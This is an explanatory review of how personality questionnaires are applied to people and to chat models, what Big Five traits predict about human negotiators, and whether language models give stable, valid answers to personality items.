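# Personality traits in large language models and how they negotiate, compared with people

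## What a personality trait is and how bargaining behaviour is measured

Large language models are programs that learn from very large collections of text and write text in reply to a prompt. Chat models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, are language models trained further to hold a conversation. People who use several of them often describe one as chatty and another as cautious. Since about 2023, a growing number of researchers have tested that impression by giving chat models the personality questionnaires that psychologists use on people. Others have told the models to play a certain kind of person and had them haggle over a price or settle a quarrel.

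Kwon, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Truly Embody Human Personality?* that researchers increasingly use chat models to stand in for people in simulated mediation, negotiation and disputes. A trainee mediator who practises on a "disagreeable" model learns something useful only if the model behaves roughly as a disagreeable person would. People who let a model bargain for them would also like to know how it tends to bargain. Both questions depend on ideas from psychology and negotiation research that long predate the models.

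### Traits and the Big Five

A trait is a lasting tendency to behave in a certain way, averaged over many situations. Someone who sits silently through a funeral can still be talkative, because the trait describes how they behave on average.

The standard description of personality uses five broad traits, the Big Five. In *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, Soto and John (2017) present a widely used questionnaire that measures these traits and divides each into three narrower ones. They renamed neuroticism "negative emotionality" and openness "open-mindedness" because non-psychologists tend to take neuroticism to mean an illness and openness to mean sociability. The older names remain common in work on language models. The sample items below come from the full list on EMERGE's *Big Five Inventory-2* page, and each completes the sentence "I am someone who...".

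| Trait | Narrower traits inside it | Sample item |
|---|---|---|
| Openness | Curiosity, feeling for art, creative imagination | "Is original, comes up with new ideas" |
| Conscientiousness | Organisation, productiveness, responsibility | "Is dependable, steady" |
| Extraversion | Sociability, assertiveness, energy | "Is outgoing, sociable" |
| Agreeableness | Compassion, respectfulness, trust | "Assumes the best about people" |
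| Neuroticism | Anxiety, depression, emotional volatility | "Worries a lot" |

The questionnaire has 60 items, 12 for each trait, and the respondent answers each from 1 (disagree strongly) to 5 (agree strongly). Half the items for each trait are reverse-scored. For example, agreeing with "Starts arguments with others" indicates lower agreeableness, so a 2 on that item enters the average as a 4. This balance reduces the effect of a tendency to agree with every statement, because those answers cancel out and leave the score near the middle.

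### Repeatability, internal consistency and predictive validity

Psychologists require more than an average of twelve questionnaire items before they trust it as a measure of a trait. They express most of their requirements as correlations. A correlation is 0 when two measures have no linear relation and 1 when they rise and fall together along a straight line.

Repeatability means a respondent gets about the same score when they take the questionnaire again. Soto and John had 110 students fill in the questionnaire twice, eight weeks apart, and the two sets of scores correlated at .80 on average across the five traits.

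Internal consistency means that the items on one scale agree with each other. The usual index is Cronbach's alpha. In its simplest form it depends only on the number of items *k* and the average correlation *r* between them:

α = *k r* / (1 + (*k* − 1) *r*)

Soto and John report an average alpha of .87. A 12-item scale reaches that value when its items correlate with each other at only about .36, while two items with the same correlation reach just .53. Short questionnaires therefore look inconsistent partly because they have fewer items. *Personality Traits and Further Training* used two or three items per trait, and its alphas ranged from .35 to .66. A scale can also reach a high alpha by asking nearly the same question twelve times, but Soto and John warn that a scale this narrow loses some of its power to predict a range of behaviour.

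Predictive validity is how well a score forecasts behaviour measured separately. A man who twice calls himself generous in a questionnaire has described himself consistently, but his answers don't show whether he acts generously. Ratings by acquaintances provide some evidence because acquaintances have seen how the person behaves, though these ratings are still questionnaire answers. Among 184 people whom a peer also rated, Soto and John found correlations between self-ratings and peer ratings ranging from .42 for openness to .69 for extraversion.

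A measure can do well on the earlier tests and still fail this one completely. For example, a kitchen scale with a jammed needle gives the same reading every time, whatever is on it.

### Why a trait forecasts a single act poorly

Even in people, broad traits predict particular acts only weakly. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) puts the usual ceiling at a correlation of about .20. At that correlation, the trait is associated with 4 percent of the variation in behaviour. If two people chosen at random differ on the trait, the higher scorer will show more of the behaviour on a given occasion about 56 times in 100, assuming both measures are normally distributed.

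A trait score predicts a person's average behaviour over many occasions better than it predicts a single act. *Zooming into Real-Life Extraversion* (Breil, Geukes and colleagues, 2019) cites a meta-analysis of 15 studies in which people repeatedly reported their recent behaviour, such as how talkative they had been in the past hour. Their extraversion scores correlated at .18 with a single report and at .42 with the average of their reports.

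The reason is that any one hour is full of things that have nothing to do with the person's character: a headache, a dull companion, a deadline. These push in different directions on different days and wash out of an average, while the tendency stays in. If a trait correlates at *r*₁ with one act, and any two acts correlate with each other at ρ, then its correlation with the average of *n* acts is

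*r*ₙ = *r*₁ × √(*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1) ρ))

If a trait correlates .18 with a single act, and the average correlation between acts (ρ) is .15, the trait will correlate .37 with the average of ten acts and .43 with the average of thirty. The .42 in the real data may be somewhat inflated, since the same people supplied both the trait score and the reports of behaviour.

Situations also affect how strongly a trait shows in behaviour. In two studies that followed people through their daily interactions, Breil and colleagues found that almost everyone was more sociable in pleasant, low-effort settings than in demanding ones, and that this was especially true of extraverts. The difference between extraverts and less extraverted people can therefore be obvious at a party but smaller in a study group. Likewise, a given trait may not show when people bargain.

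Besides averaging, the other remedy is to ask a narrower question. Kocielnik and colleagues contrast the Big Five with questions about what a person intends to do in one specified task, which correlate with human behaviour at about .47. For a card game, such a question asks whether the respondent intends "to flip cards carefully", while a Big Five item would ask whether they are a cautious person. The answer to the narrower question is of little use outside the card game.

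Bargaining experiments usually observe each person in one negotiation, with one partner, over one set of issues, and measure personality with broad scales. This makes a link between personality and bargaining hard to detect. If the true correlation is .20, an experiment needs about 194 people to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it at the conventional 5 percent significance threshold. A small study that finds no link between a trait and a bargaining outcome is therefore weak evidence that none exists, whether it studied people or models.

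### The vocabulary of bargaining

Suppose a woman is selling a used cargo bicycle. The lowest price she would accept is 600 euros, which is her reservation price. The buyer would pay at most 750 euros, which is the buyer's reservation price. Any price between the two leaves both of them better off than no sale, and this range is called the zone of agreement. Neither knows the other's reservation price, so neither knows the full range.

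Her opening offer is 900 euros and his is 500. She comes down to 800. This move towards his position is a concession of 100. He goes up to 600, and after two more rounds they agree on 690. She ends 90 euros above her limit and he ends 60 below his, so she has taken 60 percent of the 150 euros between their limits.

If his limit had been 550, there would have been no zone of agreement, and both sides would have been right to walk away. A high rate of agreement is therefore not in itself a sign of skill, since a negotiator who accepts everything will agree every time, sometimes at a loss. In most experiments, the researcher gives each side its reservation price in advance, and can then tell whether walking away was sensible or missed a possible deal, and how much of the surplus each side got.

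Haggling over the price alone is distributive bargaining, in which one side's gain is the other's loss. Delivery adds a second issue. The buyer needs the bicycle by Friday and would pay 60 euros to have it delivered, while the seller drives past his street anyway and would do it for 10. If she delivers and the price goes up by 35 euros, each is 25 euros better off than before. This is integrative bargaining, in which the two sides weigh several issues differently and can both gain by trading between them. An observer should therefore read a concession according to the issue it concerns, because a price cut costs the seller exactly what the buyer gains, but delivery costs her much less than it is worth to him.

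When a negotiation covers several issues, researchers weight each issue by how much it matters to each participant. A participant's score is the sum of the share they obtained on each issue multiplied by that issue's weight. In the dispute that Kwon and colleagues use, the buyer and seller of a sports jersey sold online argue about a refund, the bad reviews each has posted and who should apologise. A buyer who puts 60 points on the refund, 30 on an apology and 10 on the reviews, and who gets half the refund, a full apology and nothing on the reviews, scores 60.

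### Coding what negotiators say

Final scores don't show how the parties reached them, so researchers label what each side says. The most important scheme for what follows is interests-rights-power coding, which grew out of a 1988 book on dispute resolution by William Ury, Jeanne Brett and Stephen Goldberg. Parties to a dispute can talk about what they need (interests), who is in the right under some rule or norm (rights), or what they can do to each other (power). *Rehearsal (2023)*, a paper by Shaikh and colleagues on software for practising difficult conversations, explains that answering rights or power arguments in kind can escalate a conflict until it is very hard to return to cooperation.

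Kwon and colleagues use a version with eight types of utterance in three groups, plus a class for everything else, such as thanks and apologies.

- Cooperative: proposals, concessions, statements of interests, and positive expectations ("we both want this settled").
- Neutral: facts, and remarks about procedure.
- Competitive: rights and power.

Here is how the labels would fall on an invented quarrel between a customer and a furniture maker.

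| Line | What happens | Type | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The customer writes that the table came on Tuesday with a cracked leg | Facts | Neutral |
| 2 | The maker replies that the terms of sale allow one day to report damage | Rights | Competitive |
| 3 | The customer threatens to post photographs wherever the maker sells | Power | Competitive |
| 4 | The maker explains that a second delivery would wipe out the profit on the order | Interests | Cooperative |
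| 5 | The customer suggests that the maker post a new leg, to be fitted at home | Proposal | Cooperative |
| 6 | The maker waives the one-day rule and agrees to send the leg | Concession | Cooperative |

Most of the interesting measures come from pairs of adjacent lines. Line 2 is an escalation, a competitive answer to a non-competitive move. Line 3 is competitive reciprocity, line 4 is a de-escalation, and lines 5 and 6 are cooperative reciprocity. Dividing the count of each response by the number of chances the speaker had to make it gives a rate. The maker answered one of two non-competitive moves (lines 1 and 5) competitively, so the maker's escalation rate is one half.

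Some of these rates overlap. If every turn carries exactly one label, a speaker either answers a competitive move with another or does not, so the rates of competitive reciprocity and de-escalation must add up to one. Kwon and colleagues split turns into shorter pieces, so one turn can carry several labels and the two rates may not add up to exactly one, but they are still not independent findings.

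The labels are also coarser than they look. A shopkeeper who politely cites the returns policy is labelled competitive, as is someone who makes threats. People also find the scheme hard to apply. The three annotators in the study by Kwon and colleagues agreed too little when they labelled conversations from scratch, so the researchers gave them the easier task of judging whether labels from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model of 2024, were right or wrong, and on this they agreed well. GPT-4o then labelled the full set of human conversations, with an accuracy of 81 percent on a sample of 25. That figure may be slightly too high, because the answer key kept every GPT-4o label that the annotators had approved. If the errors fall at random, one wrong label in five mostly makes real links between traits and tactics look weaker than they are.

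### What it could mean for a language model to have traits

In people, the several things called a "trait" go together at least loosely, because the person who fills in the questionnaire is the same person, with the same memories, who later bargains. A chat model normally starts each conversation with no record of the others. Its answers also vary with the wording of the prompt, and because it is designed to pick words partly at random. So saying that a model "has traits" can mean any of the following, and each needs its own evidence.

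- The model has a repeatable default profile. With no personality assigned, it gives about the same questionnaire scores in one fresh conversation after another, including when someone rewords or reorders the items.
- The model keeps to an assigned profile. A researcher writes a personality into the prompt, usually as a list of adjectives such as "very trusting, a bit anxious", and the model's answers and conduct fit that description from the first turn to the last.
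- The model's conduct is consistent across situations. It concedes early, say, whether it is selling a bicycle, settling a complaint or dividing up chores, and whether or not anyone has ever given it a questionnaire.

Evidence that a model describes itself consistently, follows an assigned trait or behaves consistently is not evidence for the other two. A model could describe itself as warm in a thousand separate conversations and still bargain ruthlessly. It could act stubborn when told to, which would show that it follows instructions but not how it behaves without them. It could also concede early in every negotiation and still give questionnaire answers that change with the order of the items. In the 11 models that Kocielnik and colleagues tested, assigned personas made self-descriptions steadier between conversations but did not bring behaviour into line with them.

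The human tests are also harder to apply to a model, because alpha, repeatability and predictive validity are statistics about a group of respondents who differ from one another, and a single model is in some sense one respondent. To get variation, researchers compare several models, give one model many different personas, or, as Kocielnik and colleagues also did, run the same model under 54 combinations of settings and standing instructions. A correlation across personas can look identical to a correlation across settings, but the first describes how a model plays different characters, and the second describes how far one model drifts when nobody has asked it to play any.

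## What personality predicts about human negotiators

Psychologists have studied how personality affects negotiation since the 1960s, and for a long time their results contradicted each other. *Bargainer Characteristics in Distributive and Integrative Negotiation* (Barry and Friedman, 1998) reviews this earlier work. In nine of 16 early experiments on authoritarian personality, less authoritarian people cooperated more, while the other seven found no link. Machiavellianism, a readiness to manipulate others, helped negotiators in one study and hurt them in another.

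Many researchers concluded that personality hardly mattered in negotiations. Barry and Friedman thought this needed a better test, using the Big Five rather than isolated traits and realistic negotiations rather than simple games. They ran two experiments, one on distributive bargaining and one that allowed integrative trades.

### Haggling over a price

In the first experiment, 368 graduate management students bargained in 184 pairs over the unit price of an industrial commodity. The seller's reservation price was $10 and the buyer's was $35, so each pair had $25 to divide per unit. The students had rated themselves on 100 adjectives several weeks earlier, and a small part of their course grade depended on how well they did.

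Barry and Friedman expected extraverted and agreeable negotiators to do worse because they pay close attention to the other person, which makes them easier to influence when bargaining over price. The main danger was anchoring, in which the first number someone hears pulls their own offer towards it. If a seller opens at 45 dollars, a buyer who had planned to offer 12 may offer 18.

The prediction was better supported for extraversion than for agreeableness. Among buyers, extraversion correlated at −.26 with gain, the difference between the final price and the negotiator's reservation price. Gains had a standard deviation of $5.62, so a buyer one standard deviation above average in extraversion paid about $1.46 more per unit. Among sellers the correlation was only −.11, which could be due to chance. Barry and Friedman suggest that the task produced part of this difference by exposing buyers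 to more extreme anchors, since a seller could open at $60 but a buyer could not offer less than $0.

In 34 pairs, a clear extravert negotiated with a clear introvert. The average price was $18.01 when the extravert was selling and $23.07 when the extravert was buying, a gap of a fifth of the bargaining range. The effect is larger in these extreme pairs than in ordinary ones, but the direction is the same.

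Agreeableness correlated with gain at −.07 for buyers and −.06 for sellers. An effect of that size would be worth less than 40 cents a unit, and neither correlation differs reliably from zero. Agreeable negotiators did not make more modest opening offers either. The evidence that agreeableness hurts negotiators comes from more detailed analyses. When the other side made the first offer, agreeable negotiators made counteroffers slightly closer to it. Agreeable sellers also conceded a little more after the opening exchange, mainly if they had started with a low target price.

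Vaccaro and Curhan (2026), in *Personality Engineering with AI Agents*, cite Barry and Friedman as showing that agreeableness and extraversion are liabilities in distributive but not in integrative bargaining. Barry and Friedman describe their results in much the same way, but the claim that negotiators lose because they are agreeable goes further than the correlations support.

Extraversion hurt negotiators' results early in the bargaining. When Barry and Friedman controlled for the midpoint between the two opening offers, extraversion no longer predicted gain. Among sellers with low targets, it even helped in the later stages, perhaps because extraverts are better at declaring that they will not change their position.

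A negotiator's target price predicted gain far better than any trait did. It correlated with gain at .57 for buyers and .60 for sellers, and had almost no relation to personality. The students reported their targets only after bargaining, so some may have adjusted their memories to fit the result, and the true correlations are probably lower. Even so, goals are an obvious alternative explanation whenever personality seems to affect a price. A researcher who gives a negotiator a personality and a goal in the same instructions can easily mistake the goal's effect for the personality's.

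### When there is something to trade

In the second experiment, 49 pairs of students played a shopping mall developer and a large store that planned to move in. They negotiated a contract clause about how freely the store could use or sublet its space. Two coders rated how well each of the 43 agreements served each side and how fully it reconciled their interests.

Neither the pair's combined extraversion nor its combined agreeableness predicted the quality of the deal, with all four correlations between .00 and .05. Intelligence did predict it. The pair's combined score on the GMAT, a business-school admission test, correlated at .50 with how well the deal reconciled both sides' interests. Surprisingly, the developer's intelligence mostly benefited the store. Barry and Friedman's explanation is that intelligent negotiators understood what the other side needed and could provide it at little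 loss to themselves, but did not manage to get something in return.

The null results for personality deserve less weight than the paper gives them. With about 42 usable pairs, an observed correlation of zero is compatible with a true correlation between −.30 and .30, so the true effect could be as large as the one among extraverted buyers. An experiment of this size would fail to detect a true correlation of .20 about three times in four.

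Agreeableness had similar correlations with a negotiator's own result in both negotiations. They were .00 for the stores and −.06 for the developers, compared with −.07 and −.06 in the price negotiation. Extraversion's correlations were positive here, at .13 and .18, unlike in the price negotiation, where they were negative. However, neither positive correlation was reliably different from zero.

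*Big Five personality traits in simulated negotiation settings* offers some independent support for the idea that personality's effects depend on the task. It reports two computerised negotiations, one with potential for joint gains and one closer to traditional haggling. Agreeableness, conscientiousness and extraversion were the most frequent predictors, and each could help or hurt a negotiator depending on whether the parties could create value by trading.

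In all of these results, success means economic gain. Barry and Friedman concede that an agreeable person may care more about keeping the relationship than about getting the best possible price, in which case a deal at a slightly worse price can still be a success for that person.

### How much depends on the negotiator

Weak links between traits and results could mean that nobody is consistently good at bargaining, or that some people are, for reasons the Big Five do not capture.

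Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues (2008) set out to separate these possibilities in *Are Some Negotiators Better Than Others?*, in which nearly 150 MBA students bargained with several partners each. When people negotiate in rotation like this, a researcher can split the result that person *i* gets against person *j* into parts:

result(*i*, *j*) = average + *aᵢ* + *pⱼ* + *gᵢⱼ*

If Ana does well against everyone, her *a* is high. If everyone does well against Ben, his *p* is high. If Ana does better against Ben than you would expect from her *a* and his *p*, the difference goes into *g*, along with luck. The calculation doesn't use questionnaires, so it can detect stable differences between people even if nobody knows what causes them.

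Stable individual differences accounted for 46 percent of the variation in negotiators' economic results and 19 percent of the variation in how they felt about those results. By comparison, the strongest trait effect in Barry and Friedman's price negotiation was that of extraversion, which accounted for 7 percent of the variation among buyers.

Elfenbein and her colleagues also measured many characteristics. The Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* sorts them into beliefs about negotiation, conflict style, intelligence and creativity, personality traits, and observable characteristics. Few were reliably linked to the stable part of economic performance. The exceptions were positive beliefs about negotiation, a tendency towards positive moods, and concern for one's own outcome. So some people were better negotiators than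 others, but personality scores did little to identify them.

A later experiment found a smaller role for the individual. In *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects* (2018), Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues wanted to measure *g* separately from luck. That normally requires the same two people to negotiate twice, but the second time they know each other's tactics, so the researchers used twins as stand-ins. WashU's *Twin peeks* (2018) describes how they recruited 124 pairs at a twins festival in Twinsburg, Ohio, and worked with four pairs at a time. The twins in each pair went to separate tents, where half the negotiators sold fictional furniture to the other half. If Ana haggled with Ben in one tent, Ana's twin haggled with Ben's twin in the other.

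When both negotiations end unusually well for the same side, the pairing is probably responsible. In this experiment, the pairing explained more of the economic outcome than the individuals did. The two studies may disagree because they used different tasks. The furniture sale was purely a contest over price, while the 2008 exercise mixed cooperation with competition and may have rewarded skill more consistently. Neither percentage necessarily applies to people in general.

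How well two people negotiate seems to depend partly on how similar their personalities are. Wilson, DeRue and colleagues (2016) found that in electronic negotiations, pairs who were similar in agreeableness and extraversion reached agreement faster and with less conflict. Two disagreeable people are also similar, so a disagreeable person can have a smooth negotiation with one counterpart and a rough one with another.

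*Personality and Bargaining Power* describes an experiment with managers and workers in which agreeable workers ended up with lower pay. The difference was not significant at first, but it grew as managers learned their workers' personality traits. The agreeable workers nevertheless judged their managers' personalities more favourably. If agreeableness costs people money mainly because others notice it and take advantage, a study of a single negotiation between strangers will understate the loss.

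### Pooling the studies

In the meta-analysis *On the role of personality, cognitive ability, and emotional intelligence*, Sharma, Bottom and Elfenbein (2013) tested and rejected the old consensus that individual differences play little part in negotiation. A meta-analysis combines the results of many studies, so it can detect effects too small for any one of them to detect. Every Big Five trait except conscientiousness predicted at least one of four outcomes: the negotiator's own gain, both sides' joint gain, the negotiator's satisfaction, and the counterpart's satisfaction.

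That finding is weaker than it sounds. A trait with no effect would still have a 19 percent chance of passing at least one of four independent tests at the usual 5 percent threshold. It is very unlikely that four of the five traits passed by luck, but passing does not show that a trait's effect is large or that it involves money. Negotiation researchers have since read the meta-analysis as showing that traits help predict satisfaction but have almost no predictive value for economic results.

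Sharma and colleagues also found stronger effects in field data than in the laboratory. A plausible reason is that a coworker who rates someone's negotiating has often seen that person bargain many times, so the rating averages over those negotiations. Another possibility is that raters give high marks to people they like.

Another reason for weak results is that the narrower traits within a Big Five trait may have opposite effects on negotiation. If sociability lowers an extravert's gain and assertiveness raises it, the correlation between extraversion and gain can be near zero. Sharma (2015), in *The Role of Affect, Personality, and Intelligence in Negotiation*, therefore measured narrower traits. Assertiveness and compassion (a part of agreeableness) predicted negotiation outcomes in both laboratory and field settings, even after allowing for intelligence.

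Conscientiousness appeared to have no effect on negotiation until researchers used a task that required more planning. Barry and Friedman had expected careful planners to do well, but in their price negotiation, conscientiousness correlated with gain at only .03 for buyers and −.09 for sellers. Their instructions gave each student the reservation price and the objectives, which left little to prepare. *From Preparation to Performance*, by Jang, Bottom and Elfenbein, used a complex simulation that demanded a good deal of planning, with 566 participants. Conscientious people planned more and claimed more value. The earlier results still stand, since a tendency to prepare can only help where preparation is useful, but they came from simple tasks and didn't justify the broad conclusion that conscientiousness has no effect on negotiation.

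### Asking about conflict and watching people bargain

Other studies compare people's personality scores with how they say they usually handle conflict. Links appear more regularly in these studies, several of which Kwon and colleagues review. Wood and Bell (2008) found that people high in extraversion or agreeableness were more likely to favour collaborating or accommodating. Park and Antonioni (2007) found much the same, especially when the other party was cooperative. More neurotic people favoured avoiding the conflict or dominating it, however the other party behaved.

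The main meta-analysis of this work is by Tehrani and Yamini (2020). According to Pollack Peacebuilding's *Research Finds Link Between Personality Traits and their Impact on Addressing Conflict*, it compares the Big Five with five styles of handling conflict: avoiding, compromising, obliging, dominating and integrating. Kwon and colleagues cite the meta-analysis as evidence that agreeableness, neuroticism and openness systematically predict how people behave in conflicts, but questionnaires about conflict styles usually measure how people say they behave.

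Strong links are easier to find in such studies partly because the two questionnaires overlap. Someone who denies on a personality test that they "start arguments with others" has already partly answered a later question about whether they avoid open disagreement. The same person also fills in both forms, so a wish to appear pleasant, or a high opinion of oneself, raises both scores.

Conflict-style questionnaires also ask what people usually do, so respondents have to average their own behavior across situations. The questionnaires don't include a counterpart, but in a real negotiation, a person who sincerely prefers to compromise may be unable to because the other side opens with an extreme offer and refuses to move.

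A trait can affect what people say in a negotiation but have very little effect on the price they get. Suppose a trait correlates at .30 with a tactic, and the tactic correlates at .30 with the final price. If the trait affects the price only through that tactic, its correlation with the price is .30 × .30 = .09. An experiment would need about 970 negotiators to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a correlation that small, far more than Barry and Friedman had.

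Self-reports still have some value. Jahan and Mell (2024), in *Unraveling the Tapestry of Deception and Personality*, had people bargain with a software agent on a platform that recorded whether they misstated their preferences or invented an alternative offer. Participants' reports of their own truthfulness matched the platform's records. But these reports were about specific conduct, which is easier to describe accurately than one's general character. Some of the links to the Big Five in the same experiment were between one self-report and another, and one of them was strange. People higher in openness more often described themselves as truthful, but also believed more strongly that success in negotiation requires deception.

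### Traits and moves

The best evidence would come from negotiations for which researchers have both the transcripts and the negotiators' traits. CaSiNo, a dataset that Chawla and colleagues released in 2021, has both for 1,030 typed negotiations in which two people play neighbours at a campsite and divide extra packages of food, water and firewood. Each has a private order of priorities, so they can often gain by trading. Participants also completed a ten-item Big Five questionnaire and a measure of social value orientation, the weight a person gives to other people's gains. For part of the dataset, annotators labelled tactics such as small talk, pleading one's own need and appealing to fairness.

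A collection like this lets researchers test whether agreeable people plead less or trade more, even if the difference doesn't show up in the final score. Its questionnaire has only two items per trait, so a real link between a trait and a tactic will look weaker than it is. In KODIS, a collection of role-played disputes with Big Five scores, neuroticism has so far predicted people's strategic choices better than the other traits have.

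There is better evidence that personality predicts the moves negotiators make than the prices they agree on, when the personality measure is close to the behaviour. Barry and Friedman cite a 1995 experiment by De Dreu and Van Lange in which people with a cooperative social value orientation made fewer demands and more concessions than individualistic or competitive people. Social value orientation is measured by asking people how they would divide something between themselves and a stranger, which is much closer to bargaining than asking whether they are considerate.

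People also behave fairly consistently from one negotiation to the next. Elfenbein, Curhan and Eisenkraft, in *Negotiator Consistency, Counterpart Consistency, and Reciprocity in Behavior Across Partners*, coded what negotiators did as they rotated through partners, and found that individuals kept recognisable patterns of behaviour. So people do have bargaining styles, but researchers haven't found a broad personality questionnaire that explains much of them.

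How a negotiator's style affects the outcome is even less clear. Vaccaro and Curhan call the results of testing negotiation theory on people "surprisingly fragmented". They cite one group of researchers who found that a warm manner led to worse economic results in distributive negotiations, and another who found that strategic displays of positive emotion won more concessions and closed more deals. Angry negotiators also won concessions, but only from counterparts with poor alternatives.

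### What to expect from people, trait by trait

The table separates what people report about conflict from what researchers have seen when people bargain.

| Trait | Self-reported conflict style | Observed bargaining | Standing of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | More accommodating and collaborative | Slightly more anchoring; lower gains mainly for sellers with low targets; lower pay once managers know the worker | Well supported for conflict style; weak for a general loss of money |
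| Extraversion | More collaborative | Lower gains for buyers in a price negotiation; assertiveness predicts outcomes separately | Contested, and probably dependent on the task |
| Neuroticism | More avoiding or dominating | Almost no link to price; some links to choices in disputes | Fairly well supported for conflict style; weak for economic results |
| Conscientiousness | No clear pattern | No link in simple price bargaining; more planning and more value claimed in a complex task | Contested |
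| Openness | Some link to how people handle conflict | No reliable link to price | Weak |

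## Do models give stable answers to personality questionnaires?

People's trait scores only weakly predict how they negotiate, but the scores stay fairly stable over weeks. Researchers need to know whether a chat model's scores are also stable before they can relate its personality to how it negotiates.

### How researchers give a questionnaire to a model

The usual prompt contains one statement (such as "I am the life of the party"), the 1 to 5 scale, and an instruction to reply with a single number. Researchers often open a fresh conversation for each statement so earlier answers cannot influence later ones. They then score the answers as they would a person's.

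They also repeat the procedure under different settings. One is temperature, which controls how random the model's choice of words is. If a model gives the answer "4" a probability of 70 percent and "5" a probability of 30 percent, it answers 4 every time at temperature 0, but answers 5 in about three runs out of ten at temperature 1. Identical answers at temperature 0 are therefore weak evidence that the model strongly favors that answer. Another is the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message, such as "You are a helpful assistant".

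Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, asked 25 models each questionnaire item 30 times at temperature 1. For seven of the models, the probability of each possible answer was also available. The average answers over 30 runs matched the averages calculated from those probabilities almost perfectly (*r* = .999), so 30 runs are plenty for estimating a model's average answer to one wording of a question.

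### Which models passed the psychologists' checks

Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues make the most thorough case for testing models this way in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models* (2023). A peer-reviewed version, *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*, followed in 2025. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, of 300 and 44 items, and 11 tests of related characteristics such as aggression and creativity.

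Reliability statistics need many respondents, so the researchers added a short self-description to each prompt, such as "I like to remodel homes". They combined 50 of these descriptions with five wordings of the instructions and five versions of the answer scale, which made 1,250 simulated respondents per model.

The results depended mainly on whether the developer had trained the model to follow instructions. A base model, which lacks this training, only continues the text it is given. On the 300-item questionnaire, the base model PaLM 62B had alphas between −.55 and .67. A negative alpha means that answers to items on the same scale tended to contradict each other. The instruction-tuned version of the same model had reliability figures that averaged in the mid to high .90s.

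The table shows two more checks for some of the models. The first is the average correlation between a trait's scores on the two questionnaires, which should be high. The second is how far that correlation exceeds the correlations between different traits. The number in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, which are the numbers adjusted during training.

| Model | Type | Same trait, two questionnaires | Margin over different traits |
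|---|---|---|---|
| PaLM 62B | Base | .05 | −.24 |
| Flan-PaLM 62B | Instruction-tuned | .87 | .41 |
| Flan-PaLM 540B | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .51 |
| Llama 2 70B | Base | .00 | −.02 |
| Llama 2-Chat 70B | Instruction-tuned | .82 | .39 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | Instruction-tuned | .28 | .09 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | Instruction-tuned | .84 | .28 |
| GPT-4o | Instruction-tuned | .90 | .48 |

Only five of the 12 instruction-tuned models, and none of the six base models, reached the margin of at least .40 that Serapio-García and colleagues wanted. Even those five did not fully separate the traits. Subtracting the margin from the first correlation gives an average correlation between different traits of about .42 for GPT-4o and .56 for GPT-3.5 Turbo.

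In *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality*, Gupta, Song and Anumanchipalli (2023) object to the whole design, comparing it to asking one person to take the test many times while pretending to be different people, and then declaring the test reliable. This is a good objection if the question is what a model is like by default, because the variation comes from the invented people. It is much weaker against the narrower claim that large instruction-tuned models can keep a character's answers consistent across hundreds of separate prompts.

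Serapio-García and colleagues also tested whether models' scores follow an assigned personality profile. They collected 104 adjectives, such as "silent" and "talkative" for low and high extraversion, and added words like "a bit" and "extremely" to produce nine levels of each trait. In 11 of 12 models, scores rose with the assigned level (average rank correlations of at least .80).

The size of the shift in scores varied much more. Between the lowest and highest levels, the median score moved by 3.67 points out of a possible 4 for Flan-PaLM 540B, but by only 0.78 for Mistral 7B Instruct. Setting all five traits at once was harder. Flan-PaLM 8B's agreeableness went from 2.37 to 4.12 when the prompt set only that trait, but from 2.88 to 3.52 when it set all five. Some bargaining experiments have since adopted these adjective prompts. The questionnaire is an easy test of the prompts, because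 a model told that it is "extremely talkative" only has to recognise which items are about talking.

### What instruction tuning does to the default profile

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) compared six base models with their instruction-tuned versions, all between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters. They gave the models no invented biographies. Each model answered every item 27 times, with three runs for each combination of three system prompts (one of them empty) and three temperatures.

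The tuned models described themselves as more open, more agreeable and less neurotic than the base models. The researchers tested these differences with a regression that predicts from the trait scores whether a model is base or tuned. A score one standard deviation higher in openness multiplied the odds that a model was tuned by about 4.4, holding the other scores constant. The same increase in agreeableness multiplied the odds by about 2.1, and in neuroticism by about 0.3. The evidence on agreeableness is the weakest of the three, since its confidence interval nearly includes 1, which would mean no effect. Extraversion and conscientiousness did not differ reliably.

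Tuned models also gave less variable answers, though the paper is inconsistent about how much less. Its introduction reports a fall of 40.0 percent for the Big Five and 45.1 percent for a separate questionnaire on self-regulation. A figure caption reports a fall of 60 to 66 percent across traits, using the median absolute deviation, a measure of spread that extreme values barely affect. The figures may rest on different measures, but the paper does not reconcile them. The significance tests support a reduction for openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, neuroticism and self-regulation, but not for agreeableness (*p* = .54), which makes it harder to use that trait to explain how models bargain.

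Part of the change may have little to do with personality. A base model that picks digits almost at random will score near 3 on every trait and vary a lot between runs. Training it to answer questions would make its scores steadier, whatever answers it learned to give. The shift toward open, agreeable and calm answers is more informative, because that is roughly how a developer would want an assistant to sound.

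### Asking the same question in a different way

Gupta and colleagues gave ChatGPT and three sizes of Llama 2 three prompts that other research groups had used, with temperature close to zero. The prompts differed in small ways. One labelled the options with letters, another labelled them with numbers, and the third asked for a rating from 1 to 5. In most comparisons, the scores differed by a statistically significant amount for all five traits. Reversing the order of the options or the direction of the scale also changed the scores, whereas studies of people have found that the order of the options makes no difference.

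Some of this may come from mistakes in using the answer scale. The third prompt reversed the usual scale, making 1 mean "agree" and 5 "disagree", and a model could easily revert to the usual order. A researcher who sees only the final score can't tell such a mistake from a change in self-description. An earlier paper, *Have Large Language Models Developed a Personality?* (2023), found that some models gave nearly every statement the same answer, regardless of its content or the order of the options, so their answers were stable but their scores were meaningless.

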